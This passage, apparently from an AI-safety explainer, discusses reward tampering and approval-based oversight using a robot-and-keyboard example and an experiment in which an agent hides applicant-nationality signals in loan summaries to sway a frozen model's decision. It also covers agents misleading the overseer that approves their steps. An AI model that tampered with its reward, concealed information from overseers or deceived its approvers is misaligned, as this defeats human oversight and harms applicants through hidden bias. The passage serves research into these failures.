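Both can be right, depending on the kind of error. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the keyboard. In ordinary training, these rewards add up to a value of 100 at the keyboard, which attracts the robot from as far as 68 steps away. If an overseer instead rates staying at the keyboard 1 point too high, the mistake affects only a robot that is already there. But if the overseer believes that being at the keyboard is worth 100 and rates every step in the corridor accordingly, the mistake also affects a robot at the work station, just as it would through a value network.

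Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that training an agent to imitate its overseer avoids the problem of manipulation. Such training compares the agent's action with what the overseer would do, without judging the action's consequences. Ngo called this a reasonable exception but didn't expect agents trained by imitation to keep up with others.

### When approval brings the gains from tampering back

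Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and based the approval on that copy's decision. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it again began to hide signals of the applicant's nationality in the summary, because this helped the frozen copy decide "correctly". This supports Ngo's view that a short training horizon gives no protection if the approval already includes the long-term gain.

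The same could happen to the robot if its overseer were a value network trained on the reward that arrives from the computer. This network would rate the first step toward the keyboard slightly above another step of work, and a robot that learned only from these ratings would stop working and go to the keyboard. The experiments on decoupled approval avoided this by training the supervisor on a secure reward.

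An overseer who predicts outcomes without observing them can make the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues imagine one who consults a prediction market about how much reward a loan summary will earn. Traders who spot the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high. The agent also has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its present step. Letting it explain its actions could give the overseer useful information, but could also make the overseer easier to mislead.

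Even an overseer who judges every step correctly may bring the robot within reach of the keyboard. If the better work station were right beside the keyboard, the overseer would have good reason to approve all 40 steps of the walk there. The robot could then tamper in a single step, and it would do so if the keyboard yielded more reward than the station, unless the overseer gave that action a low rating.
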